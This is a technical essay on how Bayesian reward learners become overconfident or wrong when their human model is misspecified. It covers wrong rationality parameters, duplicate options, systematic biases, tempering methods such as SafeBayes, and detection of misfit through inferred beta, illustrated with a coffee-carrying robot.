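A learner can't detect this problem from its own probabilities. Gelman and Shalizi point out that a Bayesian learner whose prior excludes the truth still assigns zero probability to ever seeing evidence that would mislead it.

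### A person with no preference

Suppose a learner asks someone to choose between A and B 100 times. The person is indifferent, so each answer is effectively a coin toss. The learner considers only two candidates: "prefers A", under which the person chooses A 80% of the time, and "prefers B", under which they choose it 20% of the time. (With scores of 1 and 0, these percentages correspond to $\beta \approx 1.39$.)

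Each A answer multiplies the odds in favour of "prefers A" by 0.8/0.2, or 4, and each B answer divides them by 4, so the odds depend only on how many more A answers than B answers the person gives. With 55 A answers and 45 B answers, the difference is 10 and the odds are $4^{10}$, about a million to one. The entropy is about 0.00002 bits, even though the person has no preference.

An indifferent person produces a surplus of at least 10 in one direction or the other by chance in 37% of sets of 100 answers. The chance that the learner will be at least 99% sure of a preference that the person doesn't have is 34% after 10 answers, 76% after 100 and 98% after 10,000.

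Both candidates are 0.32 bits from the truth, so Berk's set contains both. Berk showed that the belief need not settle in such cases. Here the surplus keeps returning to zero, but its typical size grows with the square root of the number of answers. The learner therefore keeps switching between the two candidates and is nearly certain of one of them most of the time.

If the person prefers A only slightly and chooses it 52% of the time, the expected surplus of A answers after 1,000 answers is 40, which gives odds of about $10^{24}$ to 1 in favour of "prefers A". The learner is right about the direction of the preference but greatly overstates its strength.

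Now suppose the learner also considers "indifferent", which predicts A half the time, and starts with equal probabilities on all three candidates:

| Answers for A and B | Two candidates: belief in "prefers A" | Entropy | Three candidates: belief in "indifferent" | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 and 4 | 94% | 0.32 bits | 69% | 1.00 bit |
| 22 and 18 | 99.6% | 0.04 bits | 99.8% | 0.02 bits |
| 55 and 45 | 99.9999% | 0.00002 bits | 99.99998% | 0.000005 bits |

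After ten answers, the learner with three candidates is less certain than the learner with two. After 100, it is right, and its entropy is even lower than the other learner's.

The extra candidate solves the problem for this person but not for everyone. Someone who chooses A 60% of the time has a mild preference, but "indifferent" is the nearest of the three candidates, so the learner becomes certain that the person is indifferent. It reaches the same conclusion about anyone who chooses A between 34% and 66% of the time. Allowing every percentage from 0 to 100 would cover all of these people, as long as their answers are independent and their preferences don't change.

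Adding a general "none of the above" option is harder, because the learner would need to know how likely the answers are if all its named candidates are wrong. Gelman and Shalizi warn that even if the learner could calculate this, adding the option would usually change its belief substantially.

### Ranges of the wrong width

When a reward is continuous, a learner can report a range that it believes contains the true value with 90% probability. The Bernstein–von Mises theorem justifies trusting such ranges for smooth models with a fixed number of parameters. If the model is correct and there is plenty of data, the belief approaches a bell curve whose width matches the estimate's sampling error. A 90% range then contains the true value in about 90% of repeated data sets.

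Kleijn and van der Vaart (2012), in *The Bernstein-Von-Mises theorem under misspecification*, extended the theorem to wrong models. Under conditions similar to the usual ones,

$$\sup_B \Big|\, P(\theta \in B \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) - N_{\hat\theta_n,\,(nV)^{-1}}(B) \,\Big| \to 0$$

Here $\hat\theta_n$ is the value that best fits the data, and $N$ is a bell curve centred at $\hat\theta_n$ with variance $(nV)^{-1}$. The expression on the left is the largest difference, over all sets $B$, between the probability of $B$ under the belief and under the bell curve. As $n$ grows, $\hat\theta_n$ approaches $\theta^*$, the value with the smallest divergence from the truth. $V$ measures how sharply the divergence rises on either side of $\theta^*$.

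So the belief still becomes a narrow bell curve, but the real sampling variance of $\hat\theta_n$ is now

$$\frac{1}{n}\,V^{-1}\Lambda V^{-1}$$

which statisticians call the sandwich covariance. $\Lambda$ measures how much the pull of a single observation on the estimate varies from one observation to the next. In a correct model, $\Lambda$ equals $V$, so the formula reduces to $(nV)^{-1}$ and matches the width of the belief. In a wrong model, the two can differ by any amount.

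For example, suppose a robot averages a person's numerical ratings to learn how much they value a level cup. It assumes the ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but the real figure is 3. Then $V$ is 1 and $\Lambda$ is 9, so the belief is a third as wide as it should be, and a 90% range contains the person's true average just 42% of the time. More ratings narrow the range, from ±0.16 after 100 ratings to ±0.016 after 10,000, but the sampling error shrinks at the same rate, so the coverage stays at 42%. If the real standard deviation were 0.5, the range would be too wide and would contain the true average 99.9% of the time.

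In *Reliable Bayesian Inference in Misspecified Models* (2023), Frazier, Kohn and colleagues measured this kind of error in 1,000 simulated data sets of 100 observations each. The regression they fitted assumed constant noise, but the noise in the data varied with one of the inputs. For one coefficient, the 95% range contained the true value only 68.6% of the time. But coverage was only about 84–85% even when the noise was constant, so varying noise explains only part of the shortfall.

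In both examples, the value nearest to the truth is also the quantity of interest. The coffee robot's nearest candidate is "pour", which is not what the person wants, so a range that always contains the nearest value could still miss what they want.

### Counting one judgement several times

A learner can also become overconfident when each of its predictions is right but its observations aren't independent. Suppose a robot records one slight tilt as ten clips and treats them as ten demonstrations. If the likelihood ratio for one demonstration is $L$, then

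$$\text{new odds} = \text{prior odds} \times L^{k}$$

for $k$ copies, so the log odds that come from the evidence are $k$ times what they should be. Ten copies of the tilt raise the robot's belief in upright from 73% to 99.995% and lower its entropy from 0.84 to 0.0007 bits, although the person has made only one choice.

Habits have the same effect. Suppose the indifferent person tosses a coin each morning to pick A or B, then gives that answer ten times that day. After six A days and four B days, the learner has 60 A answers and 40 B answers, and it calculates odds of about a trillion to one that the person prefers A. If it counted each day's ten answers as one, the odds would be 16 to 1.

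Partial dependence matters too. When $n$ ratings all have the same correlation $\rho$ with one another, their average is only as precise as the average of

$$\frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 ratings are worth about nine independent ones, and no number of ratings is worth more than ten. A learner that treats them as independent will keep narrowing its belief long after it has stopped learning much.

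### Tempering

If ten recorded answers contain the information of one, the learner can correct its belief by taking the tenth root of their combined likelihood. Tempering applies the same idea with any power $w$, usually below 1:

$$P_w(r \mid c_1,\dots,c_n) \;\propto\; P(r)\; P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r)^{\,w}$$

A power of 1 gives the standard belief, and a power of 0 leaves the prior unchanged. For the person who gives ten identical answers a day, $w = 0.1$ gives odds of 16 to 1 instead of a trillion to 1. For the robot that underestimates the noise in the ratings, $w = 1/9$ makes the range three times as wide and restores 90% coverage. Wu and Martin (2020), in *A comparison of learning rate selection methods in generalized Bayesian inference*, explain that the ideal power in a case like this is the assumed variance divided by the real one.

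In the original coffee example, tempering has the same effect on the belief as multiplying $\beta$ by $w$, because the softmax denominators for upright and pour are equal and cancel. The two effects are not the same in general. Lowering $\beta$ also changes what the learner predicts a person with a given reward will do, whereas tempering only changes how much the learner infers from the person's actions.

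Tempering belongs to a wider family of methods called generalised Bayes. Jewson explains its justification, which doesn't require a true model. The standard belief is the distribution $q$ that minimizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{q}\big[-\log P(c_1,\dots,c_n \mid r)\big] + D(q \,\|\, \text{prior})$$

The first term penalizes a poor fit to the data, and the second penalizes distance from the prior. Multiplying the first term by $w$ gives the tempered belief, so a lower power $w$ keeps the learner's belief closer to its prior.

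### How to choose the power

The right power depends on how wrong the model is, which the designer rarely knows. The SafeBayes algorithm of Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, estimates it from the data. It goes through the observations in order and, for each power it tries, forms a tempered belief from the earlier observations and tests it on the next one. It then chooses the power with the lowest total loss:

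$$\hat w = \arg\min_{w} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{r} P_w(r \mid c_1,\dots,c_{i-1})\,\big[-\log P(c_i \mid r)\big]$$

The formula scores each candidate's prediction separately and then averages the losses, because a mixture of wrong candidates can predict well and so hide that none of them is right. For example, an even mixture of "prefers A" and "prefers B" gives A a 50% chance, which is correct for an indifferent person. The mixture's average loss is 1 bit per answer, compared with 1.32 bits for either candidate alone. Grünwald and van Ommen use the term "hypercompression" for cases where the mixture predicts better than the best single candidate.

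Their regression experiments show how this can mislead a learner. For each data point, the computer simulated a fair coin toss. On heads, it drew $x$ at random between −1 and 1 and set $y$ to random noise around zero. On tails, it put the point at (0, 0). The best prediction was therefore a flat line at zero. The learner could choose among polynomials of up to degree 50, including that flat line, but assumed the noise was the same everywhere.

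With 100 data points, standard Bayesian updating produced a wiggly curve that predicted badly. In the experiments, the belief moved towards more complex models as data was added, even though the flat line had the smallest divergence. The guarantees that a belief will settle on the nearest candidate require conditions that don't hold here. A mixture of curves that agree at the origin and disagree elsewhere can imitate noise that varies with $x$, which no single curve in the model can do.

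SafeBayes chose a power of about 0.4 in this case and predicted well. When the model was right, SafeBayes did almost as well as standard updating. Choosing the power by Bayesian methods didn't reduce it nearly enough. In a simpler version with one large model of fixed size, standard updating eventually found the flat line, but needed far more data than it would with a correct model. Grünwald and van Ommen say further study is needed to find out whether the same thing happens with real data.

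Good predictions don't guarantee ranges of the right width. Wu and Martin compared SafeBayes with three other ways to choose the power:

- Holmes and Walker's method matches the information the learner expects to gain with the information it would gain if the model were right.
- The method of Lyddon and colleagues matches the spread of the belief to that of estimates from randomly reweighted data.
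- Syring and Martin's method repeatedly resamples the data and adjusts the power until the resulting 95% ranges contain the original estimate 95% of the time.

All four methods worked well when the assumed noise was only slightly wrong. In a simple problem like the ratings example, coverage fell for SafeBayes and for Holmes and Walker's method as the error grew, but stayed close to 95% for the other two. In a harder regression where the noise depended on an input, only Syring and Martin's method kept its coverage in the severe cases. The comparison favours this method because it is the only one that aims directly at coverage. The method is slow, and Wu and Martin note that nobody has proved that it always works.

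### What tempering can't fix

Tempering multiplies every difference in divergence by the same factor, so the nearest candidate stays the same. *On the Robustness to Misspecification of α-Posteriors and Their Variational Approximations* (2021) extends the Bernstein–von Mises theorem to tempered beliefs, including cases with wrong models and dependent data. Tempering helped in the polynomial experiments because the flat line was already the nearest candidate, but the standard belief had not settled on it.

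With a power of 0.1, the coffee robot needs about ten times as many demonstrations to become equally certain of pour, its nearest candidate, but it still becomes that certain. A fixed power also only delays the problem with the indifferent person. At $w = 0.1$, a result of 55 to 45 gives odds of 4 to 1 instead of a million to one. After 10,000 answers, however, one answer typically leads the other by about 100, and the odds are back to a million to one. SafeBayes can't reliably find a better power here, because both candidates have the same expected loss of 1.32 bits per answer. Every power therefore has the same expected total loss, and which one SafeBayes picks depends on chance.

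Wu and Martin found a similar limit in a medical problem. They wanted to estimate how much a measurement, such as blood pressure, has to improve before patients feel that a treatment has worked. Their model assumed the wrong shape for the relationship between the measurement and how patients feel. When the error was mild, all four methods had reasonable coverage, but coverage got worse with more data. When the error was larger, all four did poorly.

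Replacing the likelihood with a loss function that counts how many patients a proposed threshold misclassifies gave better results. This changes what the learner is estimating. With Syring and Martin's method, the 95% ranges achieved their intended coverage, but SafeBayes still tended to choose too high a power. The approach requires knowing which loss function leads to the right answer, which is harder when the learner is estimating what a person wants.

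A single power also can't correct several parameters that need different adjustments. Suppose the robot assumes a standard deviation of 1 for ratings of both the cup's angle and its speed, when the true values are 3 and 0.5. The angle needs a power of 1/9, but that power would make the range for speed six times too wide. Jewson's review describes methods that adjust the shape of the belief as well as its overall width. One of these, by Frazier and colleagues, replaces the likelihood with a formula based on how strongly the observations pull on each parameter and how much those pulls vary. In their regression tests, it brought coverage close to 95%.

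Jewson describes the field as new and fast-moving. Some methods in the review reduce the influence of outliers by replacing the logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the predicted probability of an observation approaches zero. These methods can move the belief to a different target, but the designer still has to set the belief's width. Jewson notes that a better model would remove many of these problems, though even a very complex model may be misspecified.

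## Mistakes about rationality, bias and what people care about

Besides the choice set, designers of a human model have to decide how reliably the person picks the better option, which options count as distinct, whether the person's mistakes follow a pattern, and what the person knew when they acted. An error in any of these can make the learner's belief too narrow or too wide. It can also shift the belief to a different reward function while leaving the entropy almost unchanged.

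### A wrong value of beta

Suppose the person wants the cup upright and has $\beta = 1$, so they tilt it slightly 73% of the time and flip it over the other 27%. The robot starts from an even prior, sees one demonstration and updates with whatever $\beta$ its designer chose. The last column of the table gives the robot's average log score over tilts and flips, where lower is better.

| $\beta$ the robot assumes | Belief in the reward it favours | Entropy | Average log score |
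|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% (no favourite) | 1.00 bit | 1.00 bit |
| 0.5 | 62% | 0.96 bits | 0.88 bits |
| 1 (correct) | 73% | 0.84 bits | 0.84 bits |
| 2 | 88% | 0.53 bits | 0.96 bits |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.06 bits | 1.95 bits |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0007 bits | 3.88 bits |

Halving $\beta$ worsens the score by 0.04 bits, and doubling it does so by 0.12 bits. Underestimating $\beta$ can worsen the score by at most 0.16 bits here, because at worst the robot ignores the demonstration. Overestimating it can worsen the score without limit, because a flip leaves the robot almost certain of the wrong reward.

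Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, found a similar asymmetry in simulated grid worlds where the colours of the squares determined the reward. They used 1,000 candidate reward functions, few enough to compute the learners' beliefs exactly. The simulated person gave demonstrations, compared pairs of paths, or chose when to stop the robot, and each learner saw five responses of one kind. One learner assumed $\beta = 1$, another knew the true value, and a third estimated it beforehand from five responses to each of four tasks with known rewards. When the person was very noisy, the learner that assumed 1 had much higher regret than the other two, which did about equally well. Assuming too low a $\beta$ did less harm than assuming too high a one.

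Their mathematical explanation is only partly sound. They show that if a person makes a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward function falls exponentially as the assumed $\beta$ rises. They also say that a higher $\beta$ makes the robot more confident, but their proof only compares $\beta = 0$ with the limit of infinite $\beta$, and the claim can fail in between. If the candidates are $R$ and $2R$ and the person tilts the cup slightly, the entropy is 1 bit at $\beta = 0$, dips to 0.99 at $\beta = 1$ and returns to 1 bit as $\beta$ grows, because a flawless person would tilt slightly under both. They also claim that when a person never errs, the true reward function has the highest likelihood at any $\beta$. That proof leaves out the softmax denominator, and the claim fails in the earlier example of a small choice set, where a rival reward function explained the person's best choice better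 than the true one did. The advice to guess low therefore rests mainly on the simulations.

A wrong $\beta$ can also change which reward the robot favours. Suppose its candidates are "keep upright", which scores the tilt 1 and the flip 0, and "slightly prefers pouring", which scores the tilt 0 and the flip 0.1. The person gives fifteen slight tilts and five flips. The odds are about 23 to 1 in favour of upright with the correct $\beta$ of 1, but about 3,500 to 1 in favour of pouring with $\beta = 5$. At the higher $\beta$, a person with the upright reward would almost never flip the cup, so the five flips outweigh the fifteen tilts. The robot would avoid this mistake if it also had a candidate that scored the tilt 0.2 and the flip 0, because that candidate with $\beta = 5$ predicts the same behaviour as "keep upright" with $\beta = 1$.

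A learner may also need a different $\beta$ for each kind of feedback a person gives. Ghosal and colleagues asked seven people to give five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions, and made the demonstrations harder with slippery controls. They estimated $\beta$ from the feedback on four of the reward functions and tested the learner on the fifth. Using the estimated $\beta$ improved learning from demonstrations but mattered less for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. The benefit was particularly large when the learner could choose which kind of feedback to request. The study included only seven people, so it provides little evidence of how much $\beta$ varies between individuals.

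### Near-duplicate options

Splitting "tilt slightly" into left and right versions lowered the coffee robot's belief in upright from 73% to 67%. If the designer lists ten versions of the slight tilt and the person makes one of them, the belief is only 55%, with an entropy of 0.99 bits. Duplicates can also raise the belief. If the designer lists ten versions of the flip and only one tilt, the belief after the same tilt is 86%, with an entropy of 0.59 bits. The robot is underconfident with ten tilts and overconfident with ten flips, although the person has done the same thing for the same reason.

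Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, describe the general pattern. Softmax inference learns too little from a demonstration that resembles many other possible movements, and too much from one that resembles few. Their alternative divides each option's weight by its total similarity to all the options:

$$P(c \mid r, \mathcal{C}) \;\propto\; \frac{\exp(r(c))}{\sum_{c' \in \mathcal{C}} s(c, c')}$$

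Here $s(c, c')$ is high when two options have similar features. If the ten versions of the tilt have identical features, each gets a tenth of the weight and the belief returns to 73%.

An online experiment tested the model by asking people to choose between paths around an obstacle. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% of participants went left. A separate group of 37 people had two more paths on the right, similar to the original one. Softmax predicted that 23% of this group would go left, while the new model predicted no change from 47.5%. In fact, 41% went left, which differed significantly from the softmax prediction but not from the new model's. A sample of 37 is too small to show that the new model is exactly right, and participants also preferred one of the right-hand paths for reasons that neither model included.

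Twelve people then guided a robot arm that carried a coffee mug, in tasks such as keeping it away from a laptop. Nobody can list every movement the arm could make, so the learner calculates the denominator from a random sample. With softmax, the same demonstration could lead to a broad or a narrow belief, depending on the sample. In the laptop task, the new model's beliefs varied less when the samples contained 100 movements or fewer, but this advantage had disappeared by 300. When Bobu and colleagues pooled all twelve people's demonstrations, softmax was more consistent than the new model at the smallest sample size. The true rewards were unknown, so the comparison could not show which model's beliefs were more accurate.

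### Mistakes that follow a pattern

Softmax treats every mistake as random, but many human mistakes are systematic. Chan and colleagues give the example of a walker in a grid world who plans only a few steps ahead. The walker heads for a small reward nearby because it never considers a larger one further away. A softmax learner assumes that the walker considered both, so it concludes that the distant reward can't be much larger.

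Suppose the nearby reward is worth 1 and the learner thinks the distant one is equally likely to be worth 4 or 0. With $\beta = 1$, a walker who saw both would choose the nearby reward 5% of the time if the distant one were worth 4, and 73% of the time if it were worth 0. After one walk to the nearby reward, the softmax learner is therefore 94% sure that the distant reward is worthless, and its entropy is 0.33 bits. A second such walk raises the odds that it is worthless to about 240 to 1. An ideal learner that knows how far ahead the walker looks would learn nothing from either walk, and its entropy would stay at 1 bit.

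Chan and colleagues measured the harm from assuming the wrong model in 20 small random environments, each with 64 candidate reward functions. The learner that assumed softmax with $\beta = 10$ did so badly that it could have been better off keeping its prior. The harm was also much greater than the differences between biases when the learner knew which bias it faced.

In many cases, knowing the type of bias but not its strength was enough for the learner to do much better than softmax. Assuming the wrong kind of short-sightedness also helped: a learner that assumed the person discounted later rewards steeply, when in fact they ignored everything beyond a fixed number of steps, still did better than one that assumed random noise.

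If a learner models a bias correctly, biased behaviour can justify a narrower belief about the reward than rational behaviour would. The simulated drivers mentioned earlier, who revealed almost nothing about their rewards, planned seven steps ahead. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead behaved differently under different rewards, and a learner that knew they planned this way gained about 1 bit of information about the reward, out of a possible 2.

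If the designer doesn't know the bias, a lower $\beta$ is a partial remedy. Ghosal and colleagues estimated $\beta$ for simulated people who were short-sighted, who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience, or who were too optimistic or pessimistic about their chances. Using the estimated $\beta$ instead of assuming $\beta = 1$ reduced regret for the first two biases but not for optimism and pessimism, and the learner often still did much worse than one that knew the true bias. At some extreme settings, every candidate reward function fitted the behaviour about equally well, so no choice of $\beta$ could identify the right one.

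### Good predictions from the wrong preferences

People's beliefs and long-term plans also affect what they do, and a learner observes neither. In an essay on misspecified models, Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who walks to a café that has already closed. A learner that assumes the person knew it was closed will infer that they wanted a walk, and may be as confident in this wrong conclusion as it would be in a correct one.

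Their most detailed example is a simulated procrastinator called Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and does it on the last. The learner assumes that she is rational apart from random noise, and infers both how noisy her choices are and how much she values finishing. A rational person would do the task on the first day or not at all, so after six days of waiting the learner is very confident that Alice doesn't care enough to do it. When she finishes on the last day, the learner concludes that her choices are very noisy, and its belief about the reward returns to roughly where it began. The same wrong model therefore makes the learner confident and wrong for much of the period, and then uncertain. A learner that allows that Alice may give too much weight to the immediate future never becomes confident that she doesn't care.

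A learner can predict someone's behaviour accurately and still be wrong about what they care about. Suppose someone does boring work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A learner that infers they enjoy boring work will predict their behaviour correctly on 99% of days. A learner that infers the real goal could reach 100%, but even a small mistake elsewhere in its model could lower its accuracy below 99%. The evidence would then favour the wrong preference, and a longer plan would make the problem worse.

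Steinhardt's *Latent Variables and Model Mis-Specification* shows that omitting a single variable can affect a learner's beliefs in several ways. He imagines a learner that infers how much people value different drinks from what they buy, but has no record of the temperature. The learner might attribute the popularity of cold drinks to another factor that happened to vary with the weather, which would shift its belief. It might become less certain about everyone's tastes. Or it might conclude that people value all drinks about equally and choose partly at random. He expects a mixture of all three in practice.

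Steinhardt suggests testing whether the inferred preferences also predict behaviour in very different situations. For example, if the café-goer stays at home after hearing that the café is closed, they probably didn't want a walk. But a learner usually has no data on situations that never arose.

### How much harm a small error can do

No human model will be perfect, so it matters whether a nearly correct one leads to a nearly correct reward. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) answer this question in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* for learners that return the single reward function with the highest likelihood. They measure the human model's error as the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real behaviour and the behaviour the model predicts.

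Hong and colleagues' negative result covers actions on a continuous scale, such as the position of a joystick. For any data set and any permitted error in the model, however small, they can construct a hypothetical person who stays within that error but whose true reward is far from the learner's estimate. The squared distance between the two is more than half the largest possible. Under some distant reward function, this person strongly favours very narrow ranges around the exact joystick positions in the data. These ranges are too narrow to have much effect on the person's overall behaviour, but they change which reward function best explains the data. Hong and colleagues consider such a person unlikely, because the quirks have to be designed to match the data.

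Their positive result rules out these quirks by assuming "strong log-concavity". Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. The expected error then has a limit:

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \;\le\; \frac{2}{c}\; \mathbb{E}_s\Big[D\big(\text{person} \,\|\, \text{model}\big)\Big]$$

where $\tilde\theta$ is the estimated reward parameter, $\theta^*$ is the true one, $c$ measures how strongly the assumption holds, and the divergence is averaged over the situations the person encounters. The limit is linear in the *squared* error, so a model with a hundredth of the divergence reduces the limit on the error itself only to a tenth.

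The guarantee can also be very loose. For short-sightedness, they limit the divergence to

$$\frac{2\,|A|\,R_{\max}}{(1-\tilde\gamma)(1-\gamma^*)}\,|\tilde\gamma - \gamma^*|$$

where $|A|$ is the number of actions, $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward, and $\tilde\gamma$ and $\gamma^*$ are the discounts in the model and in the person. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discounts of 0.99 and 0.9, the formula allows a divergence of about 1,300 bits.

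The experiments are more encouraging. In tests with simulated people, the reward error stayed small whenever the divergence was small. The simulated people in three grid worlds underestimated how often they would slip in the wrong direction, or were short-sighted. In a spacecraft-landing game, they misjudged the power of the engines or were still learning to fly. To test real behaviour, Hong and colleagues trained a program to imitate ten people, who tended to crash because they didn't allow properly for gravity. They then moved the learner's human model in steps from a near-perfect pilot towards this imitation, and the reward estimate improved as the model became more accurate.

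These tests support the view that better human models generally help, but the conditions were favourable. Each test had only one unknown reward parameter, and in the test with human data, every improved model was a blend of the near-perfect pilot and the correct answer. In practice, a designer may fix one bias in a model and leave another in place.

### What the standard human models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2023) instead assume unlimited data, allow almost any reward function, and identify exactly which departures from a human model still lead to an acceptable reward. They use two standards for acceptability, which require the learned reward either to have the same best policies as the true one or to rank all policies in the same order.

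| What the learner assumes | Errors that leave the best policies the same | Errors that leave the full ranking the same |
|---|---|---|
| The person always acts optimally | None | None |
| Softmax | Any behaviour in which the best actions are the most frequent | Only a wrong $\beta$ |
| The person maximises reward plus a bonus for acting randomly (maximum causal entropy) | Some, but with no simple description | Only a wrong weight on the bonus |

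The softmax learner is therefore fairly robust if it only needs the best policy. The person's mistakes don't have to follow the softmax formula, as long as the best action in each situation is the one they take most often. The short-sighted walker doesn't meet this condition. To tolerate a wrong $\beta$, the learner also needs enough candidates. The robot that chose "slightly prefers pouring" went wrong because its list didn't include a weaker preference for upright.

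None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount or to a wrong idea of how actions affect the world. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) measures how large the resulting errors can be. Its distance measure is 0 when two reward functions rank policies identically and can reach 1 when the rankings are opposite. An arbitrarily small error in the discount can lead to a distance of about 0.5 or more.

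Potential-based shaping explains why. Suppose the learner assumes a discount of 0.95 and the person's is 0.94. A shaping term with a potential of 1,000 at the table and 0 elsewhere doesn't affect behaviour under a discount of 0.95, so the learner can't tell from demonstrations whether to include it. Under 0.94 the term no longer cancels, and it leaves a bonus of 0.01 × 1,000, or 10, for every step that ends at the table. That could easily outweigh a reward of 1 for a level cup. A prior that makes such large potentials unlikely would reduce the danger. Skalse and Abate agree that restricting the reward functions may help, but the restricted set still has to contain the true one.

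They also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can nearly reverse the ranking, for any human model in which behaviour changes smoothly with the reward. This can happen when a person is nearly indifferent between two options. If upright scores the tilt 0.01 and the flip 0, a person with $\beta = 1$ tilts 50.25% of the time. If the person prefers the flip by the same amount, they tilt 49.75% of the time. A bias that changes the frequency by more than half a percentage point can therefore reverse the inferred preference. With few demonstrations, a learner that keeps a belief would remain unsure, but after hundreds of thousands it would become confident in whichever preference the biased behaviour suggested.

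This may not matter if the person really is almost indifferent. But the same frequencies could come from someone who cares a great deal and is very bad with the joystick.

Skalse and Abate criticise the linear bound of Hong and colleagues on related grounds. It measures the distance between reward parameters, which can be small for rewards with opposite rankings and large for rewards with the same ranking. It also assumes that only one reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true, and nobody has shown that strong log-concavity is typical. These are good reasons not to treat the bound as a guarantee. However, the worst-case theorems don't establish how often large errors occur, and the experiments with simulated and human pilots found none.

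### Why behaviour can't separate rewards from biases

A learner could try to avoid all these assumptions by inferring the person's biases together with their reward. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't identify both from behaviour alone, even if it favours the simplest combined explanation.

The coffee example shows the difficulty. A person who wants the cup upright and usually picks the better option tilts it slightly 73% of the time. So does a person who wants the coffee poured and usually picks the *worse* option, because reversing the signs of both $\beta$ and the reward leaves the softmax formula unchanged:

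$$\exp(\beta\, r(c)) = \exp\big((-\beta)(-r(c))\big)$$

A person with no preference who tilts the cup 73% of the time out of habit would also look the same. More demonstrations would make the 73% estimate more precise, but they wouldn't show which of the three explanations is right, because all three predict the same rate.

When several explanations fit a person's behaviour equally well, choosing the simplest doesn't favour the sensible one. "This person wants to do exactly what they do, and does it perfectly" requires little more than a description of the behaviour. An explanation with a real goal and realistic biases has to describe each separately, and may well be longer.

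For a Bayesian learner, if two combinations of a reward function $r$ and a human model $m$ always predict the same behaviour, their relative odds never change:

$$\frac{P(r, m \mid \text{data})}{P(r', m' \mid \text{data})} = \frac{P(r, m)}{P(r', m')}$$

Suppose the coffee robot starts by giving upright and pour equal probability, and assigns a 1% probability to the person usually picking the worse option. After unlimited demonstrations from a person who tilts 73% of the time, it will still give pour a probability of 1%, and its entropy will never fall below 0.08 bits. Its entropy can fall to zero only if its designer ruled out the other explanations in advance.

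Realistic biases such as procrastination are harder to dismiss than the possibility that people reliably choose what they don't want, which few designers would worry about. If Alice had missed her deadline after nine idle days, she might not have cared about the task, or she might have cared and procrastinated. The idle days fit both explanations, so a learner needs other information to choose between them, such as Alice's behaviour on tasks with known rewards.

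## Detecting that no candidate reward fits

Bayes' theorem rescales the candidates' probabilities to add up to one, which removes any record of how badly the candidates as a group predicted the observation. After one slight tilt, the coffee robot's belief in upright is 73% because the tilt has a probability of 0.731 under upright and 0.269 under pour. If the tilt had been a hundred times less likely under both, with probabilities of 0.00731 and 0.00269, the belief would still be 73% and its entropy still 0.84 bits. Entropy depends only on how the candidates compare with one another, so it can't show whether any of them is right.

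### Low beta as a warning sign

*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) uses the rationality parameter $\beta$ to detect when no candidate reward fits. Designers usually fix $\beta$ in advance, but here the robot infers it along with the reward. The inferred $\beta$ is high when the person's behaviour scores well under one of the candidates. It is low when the behaviour looks no better than average under any of them, because the model can then explain it only as near-random choice. Bobu and colleagues call this inferred value situational confidence.

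The robot scores a movement $\xi$ as a weighted sum of its features, with weights $w$, and uses the softmax human model to calculate the movement's probability, $P(\xi \mid w, \beta)$. It keeps a joint belief $b(w, \beta)$, which gives a probability to every combination of weights and $\beta$. Each demonstration updates all the combinations at once:

$$b'(w, \beta) \;\propto\; P(\xi \mid w, \beta)\; b(w, \beta)$$

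Every weight vector must have the same length, or norm, which the researchers set to 1. $\beta$ can be interpreted only relative to the reward scale, so if the lengths varied, a low $\beta$ might mean only that the weights were large.

The robot raises a flag if, for every weight vector $w$ it considers,

$$\arg\max_{\beta}\; b'(\beta \mid w) < \epsilon$$

In other words, the most probable $\beta$ is below the threshold $\epsilon$ whichever candidate the robot assumes. The designer chooses the threshold, and the researchers suggest calibrating it on a few simulated demonstrations.

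In their examples, a robot arm learns to move a cup from a shelf to a table. Its candidate rewards weigh three features: efficiency, distance from the table and closeness to a laptop. The researchers gave it 19 weight vectors and nine values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 100, which makes 171 combinations, all equally likely at the start. For the softmax denominator, they used 1,500 movements, each optimal for a randomly chosen set of weights. They admit that this shortcut has no theoretical justification.

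They then compared the robot's beliefs after three demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Belief about the weights | Inferred $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated, and perfect at keeping the cup near the table | Concentrated on the correct weights | Highest available |
| By a real person with the same goal | Favours the correct weights, but less strongly | Moderately high |
| Simulated, and perfect at keeping the cup away from a person's body, a feature the robot lacks | Spread almost evenly over all 19 candidates | Lowest available |

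The third demonstration barely changes the robot's belief about the weights, because evidence has almost no influence when $\beta$ is near zero. A robot that plans for the average of its candidates would therefore act much as if it hadn't seen the demonstration.

### Tests with real demonstrations

Twelve people guided a real robot arm that held a cup of coffee. When they tried to keep the cup away from the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations led to the correct weights with high situational confidence ($\beta$). The other two passed too close to the laptop. When the robot combined all twelve, its belief over the weights was narrower than after a single good demonstration, but the most probable $\beta$ fell from about 100 to about 1. The robot had become more certain which candidate was best but less certain that this candidate explained what people did, and entropy over the weights would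 have shown only the first change.

The robot had no feature for the cup's distance from a person's body. When participants kept the cup away from themselves, $\beta$ was low under every candidate reward, and even lower when the robot combined all twelve demonstrations.

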